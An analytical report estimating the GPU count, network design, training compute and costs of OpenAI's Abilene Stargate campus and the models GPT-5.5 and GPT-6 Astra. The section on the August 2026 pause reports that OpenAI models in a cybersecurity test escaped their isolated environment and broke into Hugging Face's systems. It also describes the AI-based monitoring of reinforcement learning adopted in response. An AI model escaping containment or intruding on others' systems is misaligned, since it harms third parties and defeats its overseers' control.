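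Both rely on splitting each GPU's connection. A network card can replace its single 800-gigabit link with eight 100-gigabit links, each to a switch in a separate parallel network, or "plane". A switch with room for 64 of the fast links can take 512 of the slower ones. In each plane, a first-tier switch connects to 256 GPUs and 256 second-tier switches, and each second-tier switch connects to 512 first-tier switches. Two tiers can therefore connect 512 × 256, or 131,072, GPUs. Araujo and colleagues calculate that a conventional three-tier network with the same full bandwidth would need 50% more optical parts and two-thirds more switches.

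MRC then spreads the data of a single transfer over hundreds of paths across all the planes. When a piece of data goes missing, the sender stops using that path within microseconds, resends the piece by another route, and later tests the old path to see whether it has recovered. OpenAI says that a conventional network could take seconds or tens of seconds to settle after a failure, and that a broken link between a GPU's network card and its switch used to end the whole job.

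During real training runs, links between the two tiers of switches failed briefly several times a minute, with no measurable effect on OpenAI's pretraining. In a job on 50,000 GPUs, a faulty optical part repeatedly cut the links to three of the servers in use. The job ran about 25% slower for a minute and then recovered fully. Operators rebooted four second-tier switches during the 75,000-GPU job without stopping it. A job cannot survive a fault in the optical part on a GPU's own network card, because the fault cuts all the GPU's planes at once, but Araujo and colleagues call such faults rare.

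Some of this evidence may come from sites other than Abilene. OpenAI also uses MRC at Microsoft's Fairwater sites, and Araujo and colleagues identify their clusters only by letter. Two of the clusters have GB200 chips, one with both Nvidia and Broadcom switches and the other with only Nvidia switches. Data Center Dynamics reported in 2025 that the first Stargate data centers would use Nvidia's Spectrum-X network equipment, but because both clusters contain Nvidia switches, this does not show which of them, if either, is at Abilene.

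The published design cannot connect the whole campus either. It supports up to 131,072 GPUs, which would fill two and a half of Abilene's eight buildings. To connect all eight, engineers could add a third tier to the network, accept less bandwidth between groups of buildings, or build a separate network for each of the four network cards in a server. Araujo and colleagues say they have extended their addressing scheme to send data between clusters, but they give no speeds. The largest job they describe used less than a fifth of the GPUs now at Abilene. The published tests therefore do not show how efficient a run on the full campus would be.

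### How many GPUs there are

Published GPU counts for the campus range from 64,000 to nearly 29 million, if the highest is taken literally. The campus's power capacity is a good way to judge which counts are plausible. Epoch AI estimates that each GB200 GPU draws 1,833 watts, including its share of the server's power. Adding the usual 14% for equipment outside the servers brings that to 2,090 watts. The campus has 824 MW to power the servers and this other equipment.

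| Published count | GPUs if taken literally | IT power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 64,000 GB200s by the end of 2026 | 64,000, or 128,000 if each has two GPUs | 134 or 268 MW |
| Up to 50,000 GPUs per building | 400,000 | 836 MW |
| 450,000 GB200s | 450,000 | 941 MW |
| 400,000 GB200s with two GPUs each | 800,000 | 1,672 MW |
| Up to 50,000 NVL72s per building | 28.8 million | about 60,000 MW |

Crusoe's figure of up to 50,000 GPUs per building fits almost exactly. The 12 MW excess is about 1.5%, well within the uncertainty about how much power the switches draw.

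Bloomberg reported the lowest count. According to Data Center Dynamics' 2025 summary of that report, OpenAI and Oracle expected to install 16,000 GB200s by the end of that summer and 64,000 by the end of 2026. Whether "GB200" means a single GPU or a superchip with two, that is far below what Oracle has since delivered. The figures probably described an early plan for part of the site.

Some of the higher GPU counts come from treating each "GB200" as a two-GPU module, when the original figure probably counted single GPUs. SiliconANGLE's *Oracle reported to buy 400,000 Nvidia chips for first Stargate data center* (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that Oracle would spend $40 billion on about 400,000 GB200s, and added that each one combines two GPUs. The resulting 800,000 GPUs would need twice the electricity that the campus has for computers. heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in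 the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* also counted two GPUs per GB200 for the first phase, giving 200,000 GPUs and 200 MW for two buildings, or 1 kW per GPU, which is less than the chip alone can draw.

An article in Converge Digest made a different error, reporting that each building would hold up to 50,000 "GB200 NVL72s". An NVL72 is a rack of 72 GPUs, so that would mean up to 3.6 million GPUs per building.

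The figure of 450,000 GPUs is more plausible. Larry Ellison of Oracle reportedly spoke of more than 450,000, and gentic.news' *Stargate Abilene* lists the same number. At 1,833 watts each, 450,000 GPUs would use all 824 MW and leave no power for the switches between racks. The count would be possible if the racks drew less than their rated power or if it included spares, but it is more likely a planned number that was rounded up.

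Oracle's delivery reports provide a check on the GPU count that doesn't depend on Crusoe's figure. The share of capacity that Oracle had delivered rose from 42% in June 2026 to 75% in September, and Constellation Research puts deliveries for the quarter in between at 131,000 GPUs. If those GPUs account for the 33-point increase, the total is about 397,000. The same numbers give 2.08 kW per GPU, almost identical to Epoch AI's 2.09 kW. The dates of the two percentages don't match the quarter exactly, so the total could be off by perhaps a tenth, but the power figures, the deliveries and the builder's design all support a count near 400,000.

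### Computing power and cost

Epoch AI estimates that the finished campus has 1,019,000 H100e, with a peak of 2.02e21 8-bit operations per second. This is close to what 400,000 GPUs at about 2.5 H100e each would give. The estimate is not fully independent of Crusoe's count, because Epoch AI seems to work from the number of chips rather than the electricity. When it lowered its power estimate for the first four buildings from 421 MW to 412 MW, it left their computing power at 509,000 H100e.

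An estimate based on electricity alone would have a wider range. Epoch AI's 90% range for the equipment outside the servers runs from almost nothing to an extra 35% on top of the servers' own power use. At 824 MW, that gives between about 333,000 GPUs (0.84 million H100e) and 450,000 GPUs (1.14 million H100e). Oracle's deliveries make the middle of that range much more likely than either end.

Epoch AI assumes a mixture of two Blackwell chips, the B200 (the GPU in a GB200) and the newer B300. OpenAI said in April 2026, when only the first buildings were open, that the site ran GB200 systems. A B300 needs about 6% more rack power than a B200, so a campus with only B300s would hold around 372,000 GPUs. The power per GPU in Oracle's summer deliveries is closer to the B200's, but the difference is too small to be sure. The mixture makes little difference to the H100e total, because H100e is based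 on 8-bit operations and the B300's main gains are in memory and 4-bit arithmetic.

The capital cost is less certain than the computing power. Epoch AI appears to have based its $31.2 billion estimate on a standard rate rather than on Oracle's or Crusoe's accounts, because the cost is about $38 million per MW of IT power at every stage of its timeline. Its cost estimate for the first four buildings also fell from $15.9 billion to $15.6 billion when its power estimate fell.

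The Financial Times figure of $40 billion for the chips alone is higher than Epoch AI's estimate for the chips and buildings together. If the $40 billion is right, and the joint venture also spent its planned $15 billion on the buildings, the campus cost about $55 billion. But $40 billion works out at $100,000 per GPU, which seems high unless it includes networking and other equipment. The figure also dates from May 2025, before Oracle had received most of the chips. Subtracting $15 billion for the buildings from Epoch AI's total leaves about $40,000 per GPU. Oracle has not published what it paid, so the campus could plausibly have cost anywhere from about $30 billion to $55 billion.

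## GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the models trained at Abilene

OpenAI has publicly linked two released models to Abilene. In April 2026 it said it had trained GPT-5.5 there. In September it said GPT-6 Astra came from its largest training run so far, which used more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. It has not said how long either run took, how much compute it used or how many parameters either model has. There is also a dispute over which stage of GPT-5.5's training took place in Abilene.

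The first public hint came on March 11, 2026, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told an infrastructure conference in Washington that the company was training a model at Abilene that he hoped would be the best in the world. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 six weeks later, on April 23, so he was more likely referring to that model than to GPT-6, which some observers had assumed he meant.

### Where OpenAI pretrained GPT-5.5

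Six days after GPT-5.5's release, OpenAI wrote that the model "was trained at our flagship Stargate site in Abilene, Texas." On release day, NVIDIA said GPT-5.5 came from a cluster of 100,000 GPUs in GB200 NVL72 racks, the first of that size, which it and OpenAI had brought into service together. It said the cluster had completed several large training runs. NVIDIA did not name the site, but Abilene's first two buildings hold about 100,000 GPUs.

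Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026) had already objected in *The Coding Assistant Breakdown*, published in the newsletter SemiAnalysis the day after the release, that the "training" on the 100,000-GPU cluster was only post-training, meaning the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. They added that "it never achieved that scale", which seems to mean that OpenAI had not pretrained a model on 100,000 GB200s. They did not say how they knew.

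Nobody disputes that GPT-5.5 had a new pretraining run, wherever it took place. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the model "a new base" in early April, when it was still codenamed Spud. Kan and colleagues describe it as OpenAI's first real increase in the scale of pretraining since GPT-4.5. Signal Hub's *Semiconductors & Advanced Manufacturing*, a digest of other outlets' news, attributes to SemiAnalysis the more specific claim that OpenAI pretrained the model on Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. This is secondhand, and the passage in which Kan and colleagues dispute the training claim does not mention Hopper.

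OpenAI's sentence is true on either account, because "trained" can refer to any stage. Nvidia had used the word just as loosely a few months earlier, when Eassa wrote in *As AI Grows More Complex, Model Builders Rely on NVIDIA* that GPT-5.2 was "trained and deployed" on Nvidia systems including Hopper and GB200 NVL72, without saying which chips were used for which job.

The timing gives some support to SemiAnalysis's account. Nvidia's engineers and SemiAnalysis's own testers had been using GPT-5.5 for a few weeks before its release, so a usable version must have existed by about the start of April, three weeks after Altman's remark. If OpenAI had still been pretraining on March 11, it would have had to finish that, do all the reinforcement learning and give the model to outsiders in those three weeks. The model training in Abilene that day was much more likely to be in reinforcement learning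 already.

A press report of March 24 seems to suggest otherwise, since it said OpenAI had only recently finished pretraining Spud. But that would have left even less time for the work after pretraining. The report may have meant that training as a whole was nearly complete, or "recently" may have meant within the past couple of months.

The price of GPT-5.5 suggests why its reinforcement learning would have needed Abilene. OpenAI charges $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, twice the price of GPT-5.4 and slightly more than Anthropic charges for Claude Opus 4.7. Larger models tend to have higher prices, so GPT-5.5 is probably much larger than its predecessor. A large model generates attempts efficiently during reinforcement learning only if many closely linked GPUs can hold it in their combined memory, which favors NVL72 racks over the much smaller Hopper servers.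 Pretraining depends less on such close links, and engineers had years of experience doing it on Hopper clusters.

This argument explains why OpenAI would use GB200s for reinforcement learning, but it doesn't rule out using them for pretraining too. It also depends on price being a fair guide to size, and OpenAI may have raised its margin on a model that customers wanted more.

Hardware reliability is a better reason to doubt that the pretraining happened at Abilene. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball reported that even the most advanced operators could not yet do very large training runs on GB200 NVL72 racks. The copper connections between GPUs in each rack were unreliable, and the tools for diagnosing their faults were poor. Such faults disrupt pretraining most, because all the chips work in step. Tests of GPT-5.5's knowledge also suggest that its pretraining text ended around December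 2024. If so, OpenAI may have begun the pretraining well before September 2025, when Abilene's first building became fully operational, according to Epoch AI.

The campus did, however, have enough chips in time. If OpenAI had used the 50,000 GPUs in building 1 for 90 days from the end of September, at 35% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, it could have completed a run of about 3.4e26 FLOP before the new year, sixteen times the estimate for GPT-4. OpenAI's 75,000-GPU job suggests that the hardware also became more reliable, although the company has not named the model or the site.

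OpenAI's later statements about Astra fit SemiAnalysis's account. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman called Astra "the first run that we've trained on more than 100,000 GPUs". *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai, reported that Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said at a press briefing that the company had for the first time used more than 100,000 GPUs for pretraining at the Texas site. In the Chinese sentence, "for the first time" could apply to the number of GPUs, the place or both. If it applies only to the number, OpenAI could still have pretrained GPT-5.5 in Abilene on fewer GPUs.

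OpenAI almost certainly did reinforcement learning for GPT-5.5 in Abilene, and there is perhaps a three in four chance that it did the main pretraining somewhere else. OpenAI could settle the question, but did not do so in the account it published five days after SemiAnalysis's objection.

GPT-5.5's training compute is too uncertain to estimate usefully. The formula requires the number of chips and the length of the training run, and neither is public for pretraining. For reinforcement learning, the number of chips is probably close to 100,000, but their utilisation could be very low, because chips that generate text one token at a time spend most of their time fetching data from memory.

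### What OpenAI has disclosed about GPT-6 Astra

The evidence that OpenAI pretrained Astra at Abilene is stronger. OpenAI released the model on September 3, 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reports the company's statement that it built Astra on its largest-ever training run, with more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. OpenAI plans other Texas sites, but only Abilene had that many chips installed. Chase Lochmiller, Crusoe's chief executive, confirmed the site two days later by posting that the model made Abilene "the birthplace of AGI" (artificial general intelligence). According to Clark's remark, the GPUs were for pretraining.

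Brockman would not give the model's size or architecture. When the interviewer asked whether Astra had a new pretraining run, he said the company was not discussing internal details. European law requires developers to summarize their training data, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published the day before the release, states that the model is not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one. Together with Clark's statement, this means OpenAI almost certainly trained Astra from scratch.

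The same summary puts the amount of text at more than 10 trillion tokens, the top category on the European form. This category is too broad to help estimate the size of the run. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, a run of 5e26 FLOP could train a model with 8 trillion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens, or one with 0.8 trillion on 100 trillion. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists launch prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. These prices suggest a larger model than GPT-5.5, though the same reservation about using price as a guide applies.

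A hundred thousand GPUs would fill about two of Abilene's eight buildings, so the run used about a quarter of the finished campus's chips. That many chips can fit on a single two-tier network of the design that OpenAI and its partners have published. Astra's run is good evidence that OpenAI can make two buildings' worth of chips work together, but not that it can do the same with all eight.

### Estimating the size of Astra's run

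Three of the formula's four inputs can be estimated reasonably well. OpenAI has disclosed a minimum number of chips. With the GB200's 8-bit peak of about 5,000 teraFLOP/s and 35% utilisation, which is within the usual range for large runs, 100,000 GPUs would perform 1.75e20 operations per second, or 1.5e27 FLOP over 100 days.

The length of the run is unknown, so the table gives results for 30, 60 and 100 days. The last column uses Microsoft AI's 20% utilisation. The numbers in brackets are multiples of GPT-4's estimated 2.1e25 FLOP.

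| Length of run | 8-bit, 35% utilisation | 16-bit, 35% utilisation | 16-bit, 20% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 4.5e26 (22) | 2.3e26 (11) | 1.3e26 (6) |
| 60 days | 9.1e26 (43) | 4.5e26 (22) | 2.6e26 (12) |
| 100 days | 1.5e27 (72) | 7.6e26 (36) | 4.3e26 (21) |

The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of almost twelve, but they are not equally likely.

The figures in the 8-bit column are probably too high. In the benchmarks that Patel and Nishball studied, better software raised 8-bit utilisation on 128 H100s from 29.5% to 39.5%, so 35% is reasonable for a small, well-tuned job. But utilisation tends to fall as the number of chips grows, and Astra's run was nearly 800 times as large. If 8-bit and 16-bit utilisation kept the ratio found in those benchmarks, a run that reached 35% in 16-bit would reach only about 26% in 8-bit, and its 100-day total would be 1.1e27 FLOP.

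Other events limit how long the run can have lasted. OpenAI was using Abilene for GPT-5.5 in March, and until late April only two buildings, with about 100,000 GPUs in total, were operating. OpenAI could hardly have given Astra more than 100,000 GPUs there before April. On August 1 it published mathematical results from an internal version of Astra, which must already have been through a good deal of reinforcement learning. The pretraining and that reinforcement learning therefore probably fit into the four months from April to July. If the reinforcement learning took at least a month, the pretraining lasted no more than about 90 days at full size. OpenAI could have started earlier with fewer GPUs and added more as Oracle delivered them, but then the average number would have been lower.

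The data summary is consistent with this. OpenAI's web crawl for Astra ran until about May 2026, so the company was probably still preparing new text for the model in late spring. Some other data dates from as late as August 6, four weeks before the model came out, so OpenAI probably used it in the final stages.

OpenAI called this its largest run, which also sets a rough lower limit. Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5's chips and training time give between 1.1e26 and 4.9e26 FLOP for that model, in 16-bit arithmetic at 35% utilisation. If "largest" refers to total computing and not just the number of GPUs, Astra used more than GPT-4.5 did, which makes the lowest results in the table less likely.

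A pretraining run of about 60 days seems the best guess, and the table's results for that length center on about 5e26 FLOP. The true figure could easily be half or twice that. At 5e26 FLOP, OpenAI would have used about 20 to 25 times as much compute to pretrain Astra as it used for GPT-4 four years earlier.

In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that a run of 1e27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 GPUs, and probably more, with the H100 as the standard chip. Astra's 100,000 GB200s equal 250,000 H100s on the data sheets, but may be worth considerably less in actual training. Astra could therefore have used 1e27 FLOP, but only if its training run was both long and efficient.

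You also estimated that a pretraining run with 100 times GPT-4's compute would need 800,000 H100s for months. At the same rate, 250,000 H100s would provide about 31 times GPT-4's compute, or 6.5e26 FLOP, in a run of similar length to GPT-4's. This matches the table, which suggests the arithmetic is right, but it doesn't help establish how long the run lasted.

Epoch AI does not appear to have published a training compute estimate for GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Astra or any later version. Its *Our latest work* lists reports up to December 3, 2026, including one that tests GPT-6.2 Astra on real office tasks, but none that estimates the training compute of OpenAI's recent models. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, written before any of these models existed, Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more than GPT-4.5, and OpenAI's description of Astra's run suggests that it did. The first model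 that Epoch AI estimated to be above 1e26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and every figure in the table is above that level.

These estimates cover only pretraining. A model's training compute normally includes reinforcement learning too, and OpenAI credits large investments in both in its launch post. Brockman told Stratechery that much of the compute also went into safety and alignment, which means making the model behave as intended. OpenAI told reporters that Astra was its first model to have other models play a significant part in supervising its training, which also takes compute. There is no public breakdown of the total among these uses. If reinforcement learning took as much compute as pretraining, the total would be about 1e27 FLOP.

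### Jensen Huang's 400,000 GPUs

On September 6, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, congratulated OpenAI on X and wrote that it had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips, with "400K GPUs coming online next". He did not say where or when. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that he was replying to Lochmiller's post about Abilene.

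The post caused some confusion about the size of Astra's run, because Huang put the 100,000 next to the name of the NVL72 rack. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) correctly gives the figure in GPUs in its headline but in server racks in its text. A hundred thousand racks would contain 7.2 million GPUs. The Next Web points out that 100,000 GPUs would fill only about 1,400 racks. Huang surely meant GPUs, the unit OpenAI and Brockman both used.

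The second number has two plausible meanings. Huang may have meant the whole Abilene campus, which holds about 400,000 GPUs. Oracle was still filling the last two buildings at the time. This is the natural reading, since Huang was replying to the head of the company that built the campus. In that case, "next" would mean that OpenAI could soon use four times as many chips in one place as it had used for Astra.

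He may instead have meant 400,000 GPUs in addition to Astra's 100,000, as The Next Web interpreted it in its headline. Most of them would then have to be somewhere else. At about 2.09 kW each, 500,000 GPUs would need 1,045 MW of IT power, but Abilene has 824 MW. OpenAI has other sites under construction, and Nvidia has agreed to supply it with far more than 400,000 GPUs.

Neither reading amounts to an announcement of a training run. Chips that come online can serve users as well as train models, and Huang has a commercial interest in how people see the project because Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026 and sells it the hardware.

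### The pause in August 2026

In July, weeks before Astra's release, OpenAI models in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Astra was not involved, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). But on August 7, OpenAI said that Astra might itself be capable of serious cyberattacks, and that it would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards.

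On August 18 OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused some training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models that the company intended to release. It does not mention any pause in pretraining, and smaller training jobs continued. Headlines such as *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) could therefore give the mistaken impression that all training had stopped.

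Reinforcement learning was the obvious stage to stop because the model often writes and runs code when attempting tasks, and a model with strong hacking skills could attack the computers around it. Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI had also stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then restored these jobs one by one.

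OpenAI did not give the dates or the site of the two-week pause. It likely fell between late July and the middle of August. OpenAI was already writing about it in the past tense on August 18, so the unconfirmed dates of August 14 to 28 that have circulated online don't fit. Abilene is a reasonable guess for the site of at least part of the pause, because GPT-5.5's reinforcement learning took place there.

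If the pause had left 100,000 GPUs idle for two weeks, OpenAI would have lost about 6e25 FLOP at 20% utilisation in 16-bit, or nearly three times the compute used to train GPT-4. The real loss was probably much smaller, since OpenAI could use the chips for other work. But OpenAI said that the new security measures had come at "great cost" and delayed its research.

On August 18, OpenAI wrote that its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards. It did not name the model or the site, and it does not appear to have announced since whether the run went ahead. Astra came out sixteen days after that statement. That would have been very little time to restart a record run, finish it and test the result, so either OpenAI released Astra without it or the run was for a later model.

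The new safeguards also increase the computing needed for future runs. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning that involves tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which it released in July 2026. Other AI systems check the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computing used to generate the attempts it monitors, so the same number of chips can produce about 17% fewer attempts. If an alert suggests that a model has broken through a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the job unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

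### Later versions of Astra

OpenAI has continued to update Astra. Epoch AI had tested GPT-6.2 Astra by November 17, 2026, but OpenAI does not seem to have said where it trained that version or how many chips it used.

GPT-6.2 Astra is more likely to be a further-trained version of September's GPT-6 Astra than a new model. Epoch AI tested GPT-6.2 only 75 days after GPT-6 Astra's release, and unless OpenAI had started a new model earlier, it would have had to fit pretraining, reinforcement learning and safety testing into that time. The European data summary also suggests further training, because its training data figures cover GPT-6 Astra "and all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle." OpenAI may have expected to improve the model without another large pretraining run. If so, most of the extra computing for GPT-6.2 Astra went into reinforcement learning, possibly including the run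 that was on hold in August.

Abilene would have been convenient for that work, since six buildings had been delivered by September and the last two were due to follow. But OpenAI also has GB200 systems at Microsoft's Fairwater sites, and reinforcement learning is easier to split across sites than pretraining.

Rumours of a larger successor, some with codenames, have circulated since Astra's release, but none comes with evidence of a training site, chip count or start date. As of early December 2026, Astra's training run on just over 100,000 GPUs is the largest OpenAI has confirmed at any site.

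## What a single run on the whole campus could reach

OpenAI has not announced a training run on all eight Abilene buildings. At Epoch AI's estimated peak of 2.02e21 8-bit operations per second, a 100-day run on all eight at 35% utilisation would use about 6e27 FLOP, roughly 290 times as much as GPT-4's training run and 12 times the best guess for GPT-6 Astra's. Training in 16-bit halves the peak, which would bring the total to about 3e27 FLOP, roughly 145 times GPT-4's and 6 times the best guess for Astra's.

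The table starts from the 6e27 case and changes one assumption at a time. The numbers in brackets are multiples of GPT-4.

| Assumption changed | Low value | High value | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the campus, 25% or 100% | 1.5e27 (70) | 6.1e27 (290) | 4 |
| Duration, 60 or 180 days | 3.7e27 (170) | 1.1e28 (520) | 3 |
| Utilisation, 20% or 50% | 3.5e27 (170) | 8.7e27 (420) | 2.5 |
| Number format, 16-bit or 8-bit | 3.1e27 (145) | 6.1e27 (290) | 2 |

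The estimate depends most on what share of the campus the run uses. That share is hard to predict, because OpenAI's largest confirmed run used only about a quarter of the chips now there.

OpenAI can choose how long a run lasts, but Epoch AI thinks runs are unlikely to exceed a year, because developers will want to start again with better methods. It expects durations to grow by only 10% to 20% a year through 2030, so 180 days would be long for 2027.

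The 35% utilization is probably optimistic for 8-bit training on this many chips, so 6e27 FLOP is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. If the run achieved 20% of 16-bit peak, as Microsoft AI did, 100 days on the whole campus would give 1.7e27 FLOP, or about 80 times the training compute of GPT-4.

### A failure every few minutes

In pretraining, all the chips work in step, so one broken GPU can stop the rest. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's experience with a cluster about a quarter of Abilene's size. Something failed every 18 minutes, and restarting the whole job from its last saved copy took up to 10 minutes. That left 8 minutes of useful work in every 18, or 44%. On 32,000 GPUs, Meta had lost only 3% to 5% of its time.

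If failures rise in proportion to the number of GPUs, a job on the whole Abilene campus would fail every four and a half minutes. With 10-minute restarts, it would rarely resume before the next failure. Each stop would also put a sudden strain on the grid.

Abilene's Blackwell chips are newer than the ones in Meta's study. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) records 17 failures in 55 days on 504 B200 GPUs, which are also Blackwell chips. At the same rate, 400,000 GPUs would have a failure about every six minutes. This estimate is based on only 17 failures, and those GPUs were in ordinary servers rather than NVL72 racks, but it is close to Meta's result.

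Hardware gets more reliable as engineers learn its faults. Meta's 32,000-GPU job had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, a job on 400,000 GPUs, with eight to a server, would be interrupted every 12 or 13 minutes.

Meta addressed this by dividing the job into 10 to 20 replicas, each with its own copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its replica restarts while the others keep training. The recovering replica fetches the current parameters from a healthy one and contributes nothing for one step, after which all the copies match again. This reduced the stall from 10 minutes to 3 and raised useful time to 80%.

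At Abilene's scale, with a failure every four and a half minutes, even a 3-minute stall after each one would leave the job doing useful work only a third of the time. To reach 90%, each stall would have to last less than half a minute. Meta's software waited a minute before even marking a silent GPU as failed. That wait could be shortened, since Meta has a separate diagnostic tool that can find most faulty machines in under five seconds.

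OpenAI's network should keep some failures from stopping the job. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that if each link between a network card and a switch lasted five years on average, a 100,000-GPU job would still have its first failure within half an hour. OpenAI's jobs can usually survive the loss of such a link. But switches and cables caused only 5% of Meta's interruptions, while GPU memory, which a better network can't fix, caused 23%.

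Araujo and colleagues also mention that operators can easily remove failed machines from a running job without coordinating all the others, so OpenAI seems to have something like Meta's remedy already. OpenAI completed Astra's run on more than 100,000 GPUs but has not published how much time that run lost.

Some faults corrupt a job's results without stopping it. Meta traced 37 interruptions to faults of this kind on seven machines, and finding the causes took from hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values. A campus with twelve times as many GPUs would presumably have more such machines to find.

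### How much text the chips can use at once

The simplest way to use more GPUs is to process a bigger batch of text at each training step. This works well up to a point, but the passages in a very large batch mostly lead to the same adjustment to the model, so adding more helps less and less.

Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, measured this on small models. The number of tokens needed to reach a given quality follows a simple rule:

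tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + batch size ÷ critical batch size)

At the critical batch size, training takes twice the minimum number of tokens. Bergsma and colleagues found that the critical batch size grows with roughly the square root of the number of training tokens. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* extrapolates their result to a critical batch size of 1.1 billion tokens for a run on 2,000 trillion tokens.

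A run of 6e27 FLOP could train a model with 7 trillion parameters on 140 trillion tokens. That is 20 tokens per parameter, the usual rule of thumb for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computing. By the square-root rule, the critical batch size would be about 290 million tokens. At that size, training would take about 480,000 steps, and each GPU would process about 730 tokens per step. Each step would last 18 seconds, close to Meta's average of about 20 seconds.

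Training at the critical batch size takes twice the minimum amount of text, so a 6e27 run would produce a model no better than a 3e27 run with very small batches. With a batch a quarter as large, OpenAI would need only 25% more text than the minimum. But each step would last four and a half seconds and each GPU would have only about 180 tokens to work on between exchanges, so utilisation would probably fall.

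This also weakens the case for using every building. If OpenAI moved from half the campus to all of it and doubled the batch from half the critical size to the critical size, it would use twice as much compute but make only about 50% more useful progress. The exact figures are uncertain because the largest models in these experiments had 3.3 billion parameters, and the extrapolation goes far beyond that size.

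Moving data between chips also limits the size of a training run, though a run at Abilene would probably stay just below that limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, modeled three-month runs on H100s and found that utilisation starts to fall significantly above about 1e28 FLOP. Runs above about 1e31 FLOP are infeasible in their model because signals between chips take too long, however many chips there are. The model leaves out several real costs, so both limits could be lower in practice. However, they calculate that faster links between servers would allow efficient runs of about 1e30 FLOP, and NVL72 racks are a step toward such links.

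In Meta's network, a message between GPUs in different buildings took 30 times as long as one within a rack, and the GPUs could send more data than the links between buildings could carry. Meta kept each replica of the model inside one building, so that only adjustments to the model had to travel between buildings. OpenAI could do the same with Abilene's eight buildings.

### Whether there is enough text

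In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text once duplicates are removed. That would be enough for the 140 trillion in this example. But the estimate ranges from 100 trillion, counting only existing collections, to 3,000 trillion, including private data. Much of the web is also poor training material.

The amount of data a run needs depends heavily on the size of the model. Microsoft AI trained its model on about 865 tokens per active parameter, more than forty times the rule of thumb, because a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to serve. At that ratio, a 6e27 FLOP run would produce a model with 1.1 trillion active parameters and need about 930 trillion tokens, nearly twice Epoch AI's estimate for the whole web.

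OpenAI would therefore have to accept a very large model that is expensive to serve, or find more data. It could repeat good text, have other models write new text, or train on images, audio and video, which Epoch AI thinks might triple the supply. More text would also raise the critical batch size, making it easier to keep 400,000 GPUs busy. A shortage of good text is probably a stronger reason than any hardware limit for OpenAI to stop short of 6e27 FLOP in pretraining.

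### Reinforcement learning would fill the campus more easily

Failures matter less in reinforcement learning, because the small groups of chips that generate attempts work independently. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that everything on these machines can be reloaded, so a failed one can be working again in under a minute. Only the machines that adjust the model have to go back to a saved copy of it.

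In its reinforcement learning job, Microsoft AI used 16% of the chips to adjust the model and the rest to generate attempts. The same split at Abilene would use about 63,000 GPUs to adjust the model and 337,000 to generate attempts. Those 63,000 GPUs would fit on one two-tier network, and OpenAI has already run a larger job, on 75,000 GPUs.

The FLOP total would be much lower than in pretraining because generating text uses little of a GPU's arithmetic capacity. The campus might average only 5% of its 8-bit peak. A 100-day job would then total about 9e26 FLOP, a seventh of the pretraining figure, even though it occupied the same chips for the same time. Comparing the two by FLOP alone would therefore greatly understate the job's cost.

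### What the run would cost

If the equipment lasts five years, which is a guess, running the whole campus for 100 days uses up about $1.7 billion of Epoch AI's $31.2 billion estimate of the capital cost, or $3 billion of the higher $55 billion estimate. Electricity would add about $240 million, even if the campus drew its full 1,150 MW throughout, at the 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour that Epoch AI gives as typical for data centers.

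The run would therefore cost roughly $2 billion to $3 billion, before staff, interest and Oracle's profit. OpenAI rents the campus, so it would also pay for the interest and Oracle's profit.

A single run on the whole campus would also keep the chips from doing other work. By Lee's way of counting, and at GPT-4's utilisation, the campus could do about 40 GPT-4-sized runs a month, or 140 in the same 100 days. Researchers could instead use that computing for many experiments, which might improve the next model more than size alone would.

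Serving customers could be worth even more. If the campus served a model with a trillion active parameters, again at 5% of its 8-bit peak, it could generate about 50 million tokens per second, or 440 trillion in 100 days. Those tokens would bring in about $22 billion at Astra's launch price of $50 per million output tokens. The model size and utilisation are assumptions, and OpenAI could not sell that many tokens at full price. But if it could sell about a tenth of them, the revenue it gave up by training instead would exceed the cost of the hardware and power.

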